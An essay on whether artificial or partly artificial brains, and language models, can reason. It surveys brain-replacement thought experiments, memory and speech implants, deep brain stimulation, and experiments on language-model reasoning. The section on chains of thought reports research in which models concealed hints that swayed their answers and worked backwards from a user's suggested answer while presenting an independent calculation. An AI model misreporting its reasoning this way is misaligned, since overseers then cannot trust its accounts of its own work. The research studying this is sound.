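Chalmers sees no point in performing the switch experiment, because the subject would certainly report that nothing had changed. He nevertheless thinks her report would be hard to dispute as evidence. But an exact replacement guarantees this report whether or not she has lost anything, so someone who began by giving even odds that her experience would survive should still give even odds after hearing it. The same is true of any report that she is still reasoning. The thought experiments can make one possibility look less plausible than another, but the subject's testimony provides no further evidence either way.

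In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a real experiment called the *chip test*. Surgeons would replace a part of someone's brain that supports conscious experience with a chip, then ask whether she noticed any loss, such as a gap in her vision. If she did, they could try another kind of chip. Repeated failures would suggest that chips of the kinds tried cannot support consciousness. If she noticed no loss, that would suggest that chips of that kind can support consciousness, though it would not show that every machine containing them was conscious.

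David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel replied in 2021 that the test has an "audience problem". It needs to convince people who suspect that silicon cannot support experience, but that suspicion also gives them reason to distrust a person's reports when they depend on silicon. People who would trust those reports have less need of the test. Udell and Schwitzgebel accept that it might still be useful to theorists with suitable views about consciousness.

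A reported loss would also be ambiguous. It would mean that the chip had affected the rest of the brain differently from the tissue it replaced, so it was not an exact replacement. The cause might be the chip's design rather than the silicon.

A chip test could be more informative about reasoning, because some requirements for reasoning can be observed in performance. Suppose a chip takes over the clerk's step from the two times to her conclusion. If it simply makes her think "he can't cross" whenever she thinks about the ferry, she will give the wrong answer on the day the last sailing moves to eight. A better chip would make her conclusion depend on her premises, and observers could confirm this without trusting her account of her inner life. The test would not satisfy someone who says reasoning also requires experience, or that a thought about six o'clock must have original intentionality.

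### From a replaced brain to a built brain

If a person with a replaced brain could reason, then being made entirely of artificial parts does not prevent a brain from reasoning. If engineers built an exact copy of the clerk's replaced brain, in the same state, the copy would also be a functional isomorph of her original brain, and Chalmers's argument is meant to apply to it too.

Chalmers extends the argument to much stranger systems. Tiny people might replace the neurons one by one, then take on each other's tasks and keep written records, until a single worker did everything, like the man in the Chinese Room. Chalmers argues that this system would have experiences if it preserved the brain's causal organisation, although those experiences would not be the worker's. Readers who find this incredible may take it as a reason to doubt the argument. Chalmers also acknowledges that the switch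 cannot directly connect circuits that run at very different speeds.

The replacement argument does not apply to an artificial brain that is organised differently from a human one, as a positronic brain may be. Its designers would need to show separately that its processes met the requirements for reasoning.

A brain that was artificial from the start also has no earlier stage for comparison. Everyone agrees that the clerk could reason before her first operation, so the question is what each replacement took away. With an artificial brain, someone first has to show that it could reason.

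Even an exact copy would differ from the clerk in its history. Her chips replaced neurons shaped by her dealings with ferries, while the copy has never encountered one. Chalmers notes that the switch cannot vary a system's history, but he thinks it unlikely that the distant past could affect present experience except through its effects on the brain's physical structure. That is reasonable for experience, but history may matter more for meaning, as it does for Swampman on some theories. On those theories, the clerk would still be thinking about the six o'clock ferry after her last operation. Her copy would not be thinking about any ferry on its first morning at the desk, though it might be after a season of selling tickets and watching the boats leave.

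## Evidence from people with brain implants

Some existing brain implants help the brain store memories, and others change how quickly a person decides. Speech and cursor implants turn a paralysed person's attempts to speak or move into words or actions on a screen. No surgeon has replaced a whole human brain with chips, and nobody has tried the switch experiment on a real person.

### Storing a memory

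People need the *hippocampus*, a structure deep in the brain, to form new memories. Signals in the hippocampus pass from an area called CA3 to another called CA1. Theodore Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson and their colleagues have developed a prosthesis that records neurons in CA3, calculates how neurons in CA1 should respond, and delivers small electrical pulses to CA1 in that pattern.

The calculation uses a "multi-input, multi-output" (MIMO) model, which the researchers fit to recordings from each patient's own brain. *Memory Prosthesis*, a review, lists its parts. For each CA1 neuron, the model converts the recent pulses from CA3 into an estimated input, *u*. It then adds *a*, the after-effect of the neuron's own last pulse, and *ε*, a term for random noise. The total, *w*, stands for the neuron's voltage, and the model predicts a pulse when *w* reaches a threshold, *θ*:

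*w* = *u* + *a* + *ε*, with a pulse when *w* ≥ *θ*

Suppose the threshold is 1, the input is 1.2 and there is no noise. If the neuron has just fired, the after-effect might be −0.4, so the total is 0.8 and the device delivers no pulse. Once the after-effect has faded to −0.1, the total is 1.1 and the device delivers a pulse.

The researchers first tested the device on rats that had to remember a sample for a short time. When they chemically blocked the connection between CA3 and CA1, the rats succeeded less than 50% of the time. With the device bridging that connection, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

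The first human trial, in 2018, involved eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. USC Viterbi's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that stimulation with the patients' own codes improved their performance by 37% over baseline. A test of longer-term memory showed a similar gain.

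In *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022) analysed 25 patients from the same pool. At least 15 minutes after seeing the pictures, the patients rated how familiar each one looked. The table shows how often they recognised the right picture, depending on the stimulation they had received while first looking at it.

| History of head injury | Patients | Pattern from the model | No stimulation | Random or mismatched pattern |
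|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 81.1% | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Repeated or mild to moderate | 7 | 75.4% | 65.1% | 61.8% |
| Traumatic brain injury | 7 | 80.5% | 70.6% | 60.2% |

The pattern of the pulses matters, because random or mismatched pulses did not produce the same gain. Roeder and colleagues conclude that patients with head injuries benefited most, but in these combined results every group gained about ten percentage points. They also left out the pictures of buildings, after finding that one type of stimulation always worsened memory for them, so the true average benefit may be smaller.

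The device was off during the recognition test. It had helped the patients' brains store the pictures but did not store them itself, unlike the imaginary chip that holds a telephone number for a stroke patient. The patient remembers a dog or a lorry, while the MIMO model relates one set of pulses to another and contains no information about what the pictures show.

A later trial came closer to supplying content. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024), Roeder, She and colleagues gave 14 patients fixed stimulation patterns for animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles, derived from each patient's own recordings. A patient might receive her "animal" pattern while she looked at an animal. In 67 combinations of patient and category, memory improved significantly in 9 and worsened in 5. When the pattern was for the wrong category,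 memory improved in 7 and worsened in 9.

Most of the improvement with matching patterns was in the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Five of them improved in at least one category. But patients averaged only six or seven matching trials per category, so the comparisons had a statistical power of about 10%, compared with the usual target of 80%. Roeder and colleagues accept that the patterns were less specific to their categories than intended.

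If a pattern carried the idea of an animal, a device could use it to give someone a memory of an animal she had never seen. Such a device would be closer to an answer implant than to a repair implant. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, researchers stimulated untrained rats with patterns from a trained one, and their performance improved. The patterns may have carried information from one rat to another, or they may only have helped each rat store what was already in front of it.

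Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, warn that nobody has established how far the 2018 result applies to larger groups or other tasks. They add that other ways of directly stimulating the hippocampus often make memory worse.

Even if the benefit is real, recognising a picture is different from drawing a conclusion. The man in the rain example would still have to infer for himself that the streets were wet, even with such a device.

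### Making a decision

Surgeons treat Parkinson's disease by placing electrodes in the *subthalamic nucleus*, a small structure that helps control movement. The electrodes stimulate it more than 100 times a second. This *deep brain stimulation* relieves slowness, stiffness and tremor but can also make patients hasty. CTV News describes a patient who saw something he wanted across the room and tried to dash over without his wheelchair. The neuroscientist Michael Frank had to catch him.

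*Hold your horses* (Frank, Samanta and colleagues, 2007) reported an experiment on this effect. As *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* explains, the participants chose between options with different chances of a reward. Some choices were hard because the chances were close, such as 80% and 70%. Healthy older people, patients who had not had surgery, and patients whose stimulators were off all took longer over the hard choices. Patients whose stimulators were on made the hard choices faster than the easy ones. Their medication made no difference to this.

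Psychologists explain such results with a model in which a person accumulates evidence for each option and chooses when the balance reaches a *decision threshold*. A lower threshold makes decisions faster but less accurate. In a simple version of the model, if someone is right 88% of the time, halving her threshold lowers her accuracy to 73% and cuts her average decision time by about 70%.

The subthalamic nucleus seems to raise the decision threshold when options conflict. Brown University (2011) describes follow-up research in which the nucleus worked with other parts of the brain to "buy time" for difficult decisions. Herz, Frank and colleagues (2024) found in their review, *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions*, that continuous stimulation consistently lowered patients' thresholds when they needed to be careful. They also discuss three studies in which patients had to respond to one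 feature of a signal while ignoring its position, which could be misleading. In two of the studies, stimulation significantly increased errors among the fastest responses to conflicting signals but not among the slower ones. The effect in the third was similar but not statistically significant.

The effect depends on the situation. Pote, Torkamani and colleagues found it when patients were under pressure to be quick (*Subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces impulsive action*, 2016). In choices without conflict, time pressure or reward, people's thresholds can fall as they deliberate, and Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues found that stimulation did not affect this fall (*Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, 2018). The effect also occurs outside Parkinson's disease. Voon, Droux and colleagues found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder also decided on less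 evidence during stimulation (*Decisional impulsivity and the associative-limbic subthalamic nucleus in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, 2016).

Stimulation also does not make people reckless in general. In *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus*, stimulation made 15 people take fewer risks in a card game. Scherrer, Smith and colleagues found that impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, became less common after surgery in most studies (*Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, 2020). Herz and colleagues attribute this partly to the lower doses of dopamine drugs that patients need afterwards.

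It is also possible that stimulation affects the patient's hand more than her thinking. In a 2026 study, *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects*, 19 patients did a simple task that required responding to one signal and ignoring another. With their stimulators on, they reacted faster and responded more often to the signal they were supposed to ignore. The task needs almost no deliberation, and the researchers think both effects come from weaker automatic inhibition of movement. On this view, a patient's hand might reach for one of two options while she is still weighing them.

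Recordings from the subthalamic nucleus suggest that this explanation is incomplete. In a study by Herz and colleagues, patients judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. A change in brain rhythm soon after the dots appeared predicted how much evidence the patients needed to decide, while a later change predicted how fast the patients moved. Deciding and moving therefore seem partly separate, and the subthalamic nucleus is involved in both.

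If stimulation does lower the threshold, the patient still compares the options and chooses based on what she has learned about them, but with less evidence. This is a reason to think she reasons less carefully, as a tired person might, but not that she has stopped reasoning. Unlike an answer implant, the device doesn't supply a conclusion.

The implant does not perform the function of the subthalamic nucleus either. Herz and colleagues say that researchers have described stimulation as a "functional or informational lesion" because it partly cuts the nucleus off from its normal inputs. The treatment shows that electricity can change how someone reasons, but not that an electronic part can reason.

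### Speaking and moving a cursor

Speech implants are much more advanced. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man who is paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and whose speech is very hard to understand. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without a researcher present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. A woman with ALS had earlier used a simpler implant at home for about seven years, according to *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*.

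When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which English speech sounds he is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. When he was asked to repeat sentences shown on a screen, the system got more than 99% of the words right. He can also move a cursor by imagining hand movements.

In everyday use, the man rated 53.3% of his sentences as entirely correct and corrected another 12.9% himself. He rated 26.1% as mostly correct and left them unchanged, including "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". Because the language model favours likely sequences of words, a mistake can come out as a fluent sentence. The man knows what he was trying to say, but a reader may have no way to tell which words he meant.

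This is good evidence that the person thinks first and the device works on the results. In News India Times' *She lost her voice*, the surgeon Matthew Willsey makes the same point about a 68-year-old Michigan woman with a related disease. She still knows language and what she wants to say, but she can't make her muscles produce speech that others understand. She is the first person to receive a new wireless implant from the company Paradromics. When the company switched it on for free speech, her first sentence was "Okay, I have a lot to say." Paradromics announced in September 2026 that she had also used it to talk to her grandchildren by phone.

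Devices of this kind may soon decode brain activity closer to thought itself. People often reason in *inner speech*, the silent talking many do in their heads. In *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) note that inner speech activates many of the same brain areas as speaking aloud. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) decoded inner speech from the brain's movement areas.

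A device that decodes inner speech reads words that the person has produced, but it would need to distinguish what the person asserts from what they are only considering. A mathematician who silently says "There is a largest prime number" to begin a proof by contradiction does not believe it, and she would not want a computer to say it aloud. Paradromics says it has found different patterns of brain activity for attempted and imagined speech in one patient, which might help, but this is the company's account of its own product.

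### Whether the action feels like one's own

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed, received a Neuralink brain implant and used it to play chess on a screen. He said, "It just became intuitive for me to imagine the cursor moving." The philosopher Dvija Mehta, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink brain implant reframes our ideas of self-identity*, takes this remark to suggest that Arbaugh felt responsible for the moves.

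Mehta nevertheless sees a problem she calls the "contemplation conundrum". Suppose Arbaugh imagines moving a pawn to d3, then decides on d4. If the implant responds to the first thought, it makes a move he only considered. She cites a 2012 study whose authors concluded that no event in the brain qualifies as an intention to act. If they are right, no device could reliably detect when imagining a move becomes intending it.

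The results from speech implants are more encouraging than this suggests, since Paradromics claims it can distinguish trying to speak from imagining speaking. Users can also catch a device's mistakes. In about one sentence in eight, the man with ALS noticed that the screen showed words he had not intended and changed them.

Deep brain stimulation raises a different worry because it can change a person's moods and choices, not just carry out their decisions. Some patients have said they no longer felt like themselves, but researchers disagree about how common this is and whether stimulation causes it.

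Such feelings matter to patients, but they are weak evidence about reasoning. Mr Truetemp accepts the thoughts his implanted thermometer produces as if they were his own, though he inferred none of them. The patient who forgot his wheelchair may also have felt that crossing the room was entirely his own idea. Conversely, someone might find a memory chip unsettling and still reason well from what it helped her remember.

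### The extended mind

Mehta suggests that Arbaugh's implant could count as part of his mind. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's thinking can take place partly in objects outside the body. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up its address there. Clark and Chalmers hold that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, just as other people have beliefs they aren't currently thinking about.

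Otto's notebook counts as part of his memory because he always has it with him, can easily consult it, and trusts it without question. Truetemp's thermometer meets these conditions at least as well. But Clark and Chalmers also suggest, less confidently, that the person must have consciously accepted the information in the past. Otto did so when he wrote each entry, whereas Truetemp never accepted anything that went into his device. If this fourth condition is necessary, Truetemp doesn't believe a reading in his thermometer until it becomes a conscious thought.

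Critics reply that the words in Otto's notebook have only derived intentionality, so he forms a new belief when he reads them. This argument is harder to make against a device that helps the hippocampus store a memory, because the patient remembers the picture without reading anything.

But storing a belief is different from drawing a conclusion. Otto's notebook might contain both "The museum closes on Mondays" and "Today is Monday", but he would still have to put them together. Clark and Chalmers give another example that is closer to reasoning, in which a computer game player has to fit falling shapes into gaps. They suggest that a future player might have an implant that rotates the shapes for her, which she could use instead of imagining the rotation. They argue that the implant's work would be just as much a part of her thinking as imagining the rotation.

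This is plausible, because she chooses when to use the implant and decides where the shape should go. Her implant is like a repair implant that supplies one step in a calculation. Arbaugh's device is different because it only moves the piece. Even if the device is part of his mind, he works out which move is best without it.

Someone who accepts the extended mind could go further and say that the engineer and his answer implant *together* worked out that the bridge would hold, which resembles the systems reply to the Chinese Room. But the engineer still could not explain why the bridge would hold, or notice if the device had used the wrong weight for the lorry. Calling the device a part of him does not give him these abilities. Neither does thinking of it as part of himself, which Mehta proposes as a way for people to own an implant's actions.

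### Whether an implant has replaced any reasoning

None of these devices has taken over the step from premises to conclusion. In the human memory trials, the hippocampus was still in place, and the stimulation was meant to reinforce its activity. The device did more in the experiment with the blocked connection, but the subjects were rats and the task was to remember a sample.

Replacement neurons are at an even earlier stage. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, describes two electronic circuits that imitate the firing of neurons and are linked by a *memristor*, a component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. The system's signals produced electrical responses in living tissue. The system falls far short of the chips in Chalmers's thought experiment.

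The rat experiment shows that exact copying may not always be necessary. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* explains that a device can bypass a damaged region if it restores the signals that the region would have sent to the next one. The device's internal wiring can be quite different from the region's. An input-output functionalist would accept such a replacement, but a mainstream functionalist might not. The difference in wiring matters little if the region only helps to store a memory, but if the region were used to draw conclusions, it would matter whether the device computed them or looked them up in a table.

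People with implants also provide little evidence about an artificial brain. Schweizer points out in *Artificial Brains and Hybrid Minds* that they still have a living human brain at their core. If reasoning requires experience, metabolism or a soul, these patients presumably still have it.

A more relevant trial would need a patient who could remember facts but could no longer combine them. Doctors might tell her that Ann is taller than Beth and that Beth is taller than Cara, then ask whether Ann is taller than Cara. If she could answer correctly only with the device on, and still did so when they changed the facts, the device would be contributing to the inference as well as to her memory. Reppert and Ross could accept this result without changing their views, since neither thinks that neurons do all the reasoning.

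## Experiments on how language models reason

Nobody has yet tested an implant on a patient who can remember facts but not combine them, but researchers can run similar tests on language models. They can change one premise of a problem and see whether the answer changes, and they can alter a model's internal states while it works. Language models are also wholly artificial, so nobody can attribute their successes to a living brain.

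A language model is a network of artificial neurons, each of which adds up weighted signals and passes on a result. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, developers first adjust the weights until the network is good at predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. They then train it further to give answers that people prefer. To write a reply, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats.

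A language model's artificial neurons only loosely resemble living ones, and it trains on far more words than any child hears. It is therefore not a functional isomorph of anyone, and its failures are poor evidence about a brain whose neurons have been replaced with artificial parts. Its successes matter more, because if a language model reasons, then reasoning requires neither living neurons nor a brain's wiring. An artificial brain of another design might reason even if language models don't.

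### Changing the details of a problem

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether models follow the logic of school arithmetic problems or match them to familiar examples. They turned 100 problems from a popular test into templates and filled in new names and numbers. A pupil who understood one version should be able to solve the others, but the models' scores varied between versions and usually fell when the numbers changed.

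The researchers also added irrelevant details to math problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are small. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Details like this lowered scores by up to 65%.

Those models are now old, but Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems can still fail on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Such mistakes suggest that a model has responded to the familiar wording rather than the actual question. They are evidence about how the model reaches its answer, because they show what the answer depends on.

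The evidence is not decisive. If sensitivity to irrelevant content ruled out reasoning, it would rule out reasoning in people too, since they are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which language models showed the same bias and were less confident on the problems that people took longer to answer.

### The Tower of Hanoi

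In June 2025, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long *chain of thought* before they answer. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, she moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the nine on top of it. One disk takes 1 move, and each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves and ten take 1,023.

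Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell to nearly zero. Near that point they also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room to write more. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models only had to carry it out, but they still failed at about the same number of disks.

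Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection, which was clearly right, concerned the scoring of another of Apple's puzzles. In it, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for not finding one. They removed these cases from a revised version of their paper, and added that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though three pairs need only 11 crossings.

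In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on river-crossing puzzles, using only solvable ones. It reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work, so the length of the solution was not the main difficulty.

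Lawsen also argued that the models reached the limit on the length of their answers to the Tower of Hanoi. That limit was 64,000 tokens, and a solution for ten disks needs roughly 10,000, at about ten tokens a move. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models cut long answers short. One had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. But stopping early would not explain wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

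Later experiments also count against Lawsen's explanation. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. No model ran out of room for its answer, but Gemini still struggled at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without end.

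When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that solved the puzzle for 15 disks, several models succeeded, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues point out that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training text. The result therefore shows that the models can state the method, but not that they could have worked it out.

A better defence of the models is that a small chance of error on each move adds up over many moves. If a model gets each move right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting every move right is *p* raised to the power of the number of moves.

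| Disks | Moves | Chance of success if each move is 99% reliable | Chance of success if each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that gets 99 of every 100 moves right will therefore usually solve five disks and almost never solve ten, though it chooses each move in the same way. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. The researchers shuffled the labels on ten disks, so that models could not recite a memorised solution, and asked for different numbers of moves. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, in the pattern one would expect if small random errors were building up.

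These errors probably don't come from randomness in how models choose tokens. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, it failed at eight disks, though it had succeeded 18.2% of the time with some randomness. Small errors could still arise in the calculations before each choice. However, a constant error rate does not easily explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

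Newer models seem to have a similar limit. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles and reports that performance collapses sharply once a puzzle needs more steps than a model can keep track of. One remedy is to check every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the Tower of Hanoi into single moves, calls a model several times for each move, and chooses the move by a vote among the answers. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes over a million moves, without a mistake.

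The puzzles mainly test whether models reach right answers. If the ferry clerk had to list 1,023 moves from memory, she would probably lose her place, and nobody would conclude that she can't reason. The models' failure to do better when given the solution method is better evidence of how they reach their answers, because someone who understands a method can normally use it. But people who understand long division still make mistakes when they do it.

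### What high scores leave open

Results on other tests suggest the opposite. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in a corrected set. It now seems clear that language models can reach right answers to hard problems.

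A language model can get a right answer by recalling it instead of working it out. Shojaee and colleagues give a possible example from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, but models did worse. One explanation is that the models' training text included the 2024 problems and their solutions.

Millière and Buckner distinguish a system's *performance* on a test from its *competence*, the ability the test is meant to measure. A model can succeed by using a shortcut, or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability, as the models did when the river could not be crossed. They deny that language models are literally like Block's lookup machine. Models memorise some passages word for word, but they have a limited capacity to do so and also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

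A more careful sceptic says that models blend the solutions of similar problems and fail when they have seen nothing similar. This becomes harder to believe as models solve more original problems, but it is hard to measure how closely a new problem resembles anything in trillions of words of training text. No score could show that the numbers mean anything to the model, or that it has experiences.

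### Looking inside a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They looked for *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as "a number near 60" or "ends in 9". They then suppressed or replaced some of these to see what changed.

The model worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the total, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Suppose the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97. The only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer the model gave.

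When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the model had used a different one.

The model was not simply retrieving a stored total. Its feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in quite different texts, such as when it had to predict the year of a journal volume. Ross would still deny that the model was adding at all, but a shopper who estimates a bill and then checks the last digit uses a similar method, and most people would say she has worked out the total.

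Another example in the study is closer to ordinary inference. Asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The researchers found an intermediate step with features for Texas, as well as a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" that bypassed this step. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

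This resembles the test that Sam failed, since almost any evidence would have led her to conclude that Real Madrid had lost. The model's answer changed appropriately when one of the thoughts leading to it changed, if "thought" is the right word. This is better evidence about how the model reached its answer than a high score would be, although Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

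Millière and Buckner use a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea to explain what experiments on reasoning in language models should look for. Some transitions depend on particular contents, as when "Curiosity killed the" leads to "cat". Others follow a procedure that works the same way whatever the contents are, as modus ponens does. Millière and Buckner describe a small model that researchers trained to follow chains of assignments in computer programs. For instance, if *a* is 7, *b* is *a*, and *c* is *b*, then *c* is 7. The model relied on shortcuts at first, but later learned a procedure that didn't depend on which letters or numbers appeared.

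Models trained on ordinary text apply logic less consistently. In one study, a model had a general mechanism for syllogisms, something like a rule of logic, but its knowledge of the world could override that mechanism when the valid conclusion was false. People similarly fail to apply logic when they accept a bad argument because they like its conclusion.

Other experiments examine what a model's internal states represent. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and could then read the positions of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered the activity for one square, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Its internal states therefore functioned partly as a representation of the board, though later research suggests that the model relied on many separate rules of thumb rather than one consistent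 method.

Researchers have had more trouble finding beliefs in language models. To reason from a premise in the ordinary way, a thinker has to accept it, and researchers have tried to identify the internal states in which a model treats a statement as true. Millière and Buckner describe detectors for these states that seemed to work until researchers tested them on negations of the same statements, where they did worse than chance. The fault may be in the detectors rather than the models, but nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's internal states what it believes, if it believes anything.

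### Whether the written steps produce the answer

In a chain of thought, a model writes out its premises and intermediate conclusions before it answers. The model does only a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing down intermediate results can let it solve problems that are too long for a single step. The text is direct evidence of reasoning only if it shows how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought that does this *faithful*.

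In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

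Lindsey and colleagues found a similar case by examining a model's internal computation. They gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it, together with a user's suggested answer. The model wrote out what looked like an independent calculation, but, like a person rationalising, it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find an intermediate figure that would lead to it.

Some results suggest that the meaning of the written steps may not matter much. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which models did as well or better after training on invalid or nonsensical chains of thought. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) mentions an experiment in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as written reasoning, while a model failed if it wrote neither. The filler tokens gave the model more opportunity to calculate, but a reader could not have learned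 from them what it was calculating.

Models can also do a fair amount without writing anything down. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long a task, measured by the time people take to do it, a model can complete half the time with no chain of thought. The estimate was about 53 seconds for GPT-4 and about three minutes for GPT-5.5, although the uncertainty for GPT-5.5 ran from less than one minute to 62 minutes. When a model writes out steps for a short problem, it therefore might not be using them to reach its answer. It is more likely to use them for a problem that takes people many hours.

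Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by changing the text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then let the model continue. The final answer changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. If the answer stays the same when a step changes, the model did not base its answer on that step, however sensible the step looks.

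### How people misreport their reasons

People are also poor at reporting how they think. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested that it had affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

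Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment by Norman Maier, which resembles the study with hints. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and many of them found the solution within a minute. Fewer than a third of those who found it said the hint had helped.

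According to Nisbett and Wilson, people often explain their own behaviour as an onlooker would, using general ideas about what usually causes it. Claude's account of carrying the 1 may have a similar origin, because its training text contains many explanations of school addition and presumably none of the method it used. Researchers, including Gurnee and colleagues in July 2026, have begun to study which of their internal states models can put into words.

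Someone who gives a false account of their reasons may still have had reasons. The people in Maier's experiment understood that a swinging cord would come within reach, even if they were wrong about what gave them the idea. Similarly, Claude's false account of its addition doesn't show that it failed to work out the total. But we have grounds besides their explanations for thinking that people reason. Someone who believes that a model reasons because it explains itself so well loses most of their evidence if those explanations are false.

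### Whether a system that predicts words can reason

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models only appear to reason. They concentrate on *abduction*, the inference from an effect to a likely cause, such as from a wet lawn to rain. If someone asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil and then pick the battery as more likely, as a mechanic might. But Floridi and colleagues hold that the model has only predicted how a human explanation would usually continue, and has not inferred a cause as a person would.

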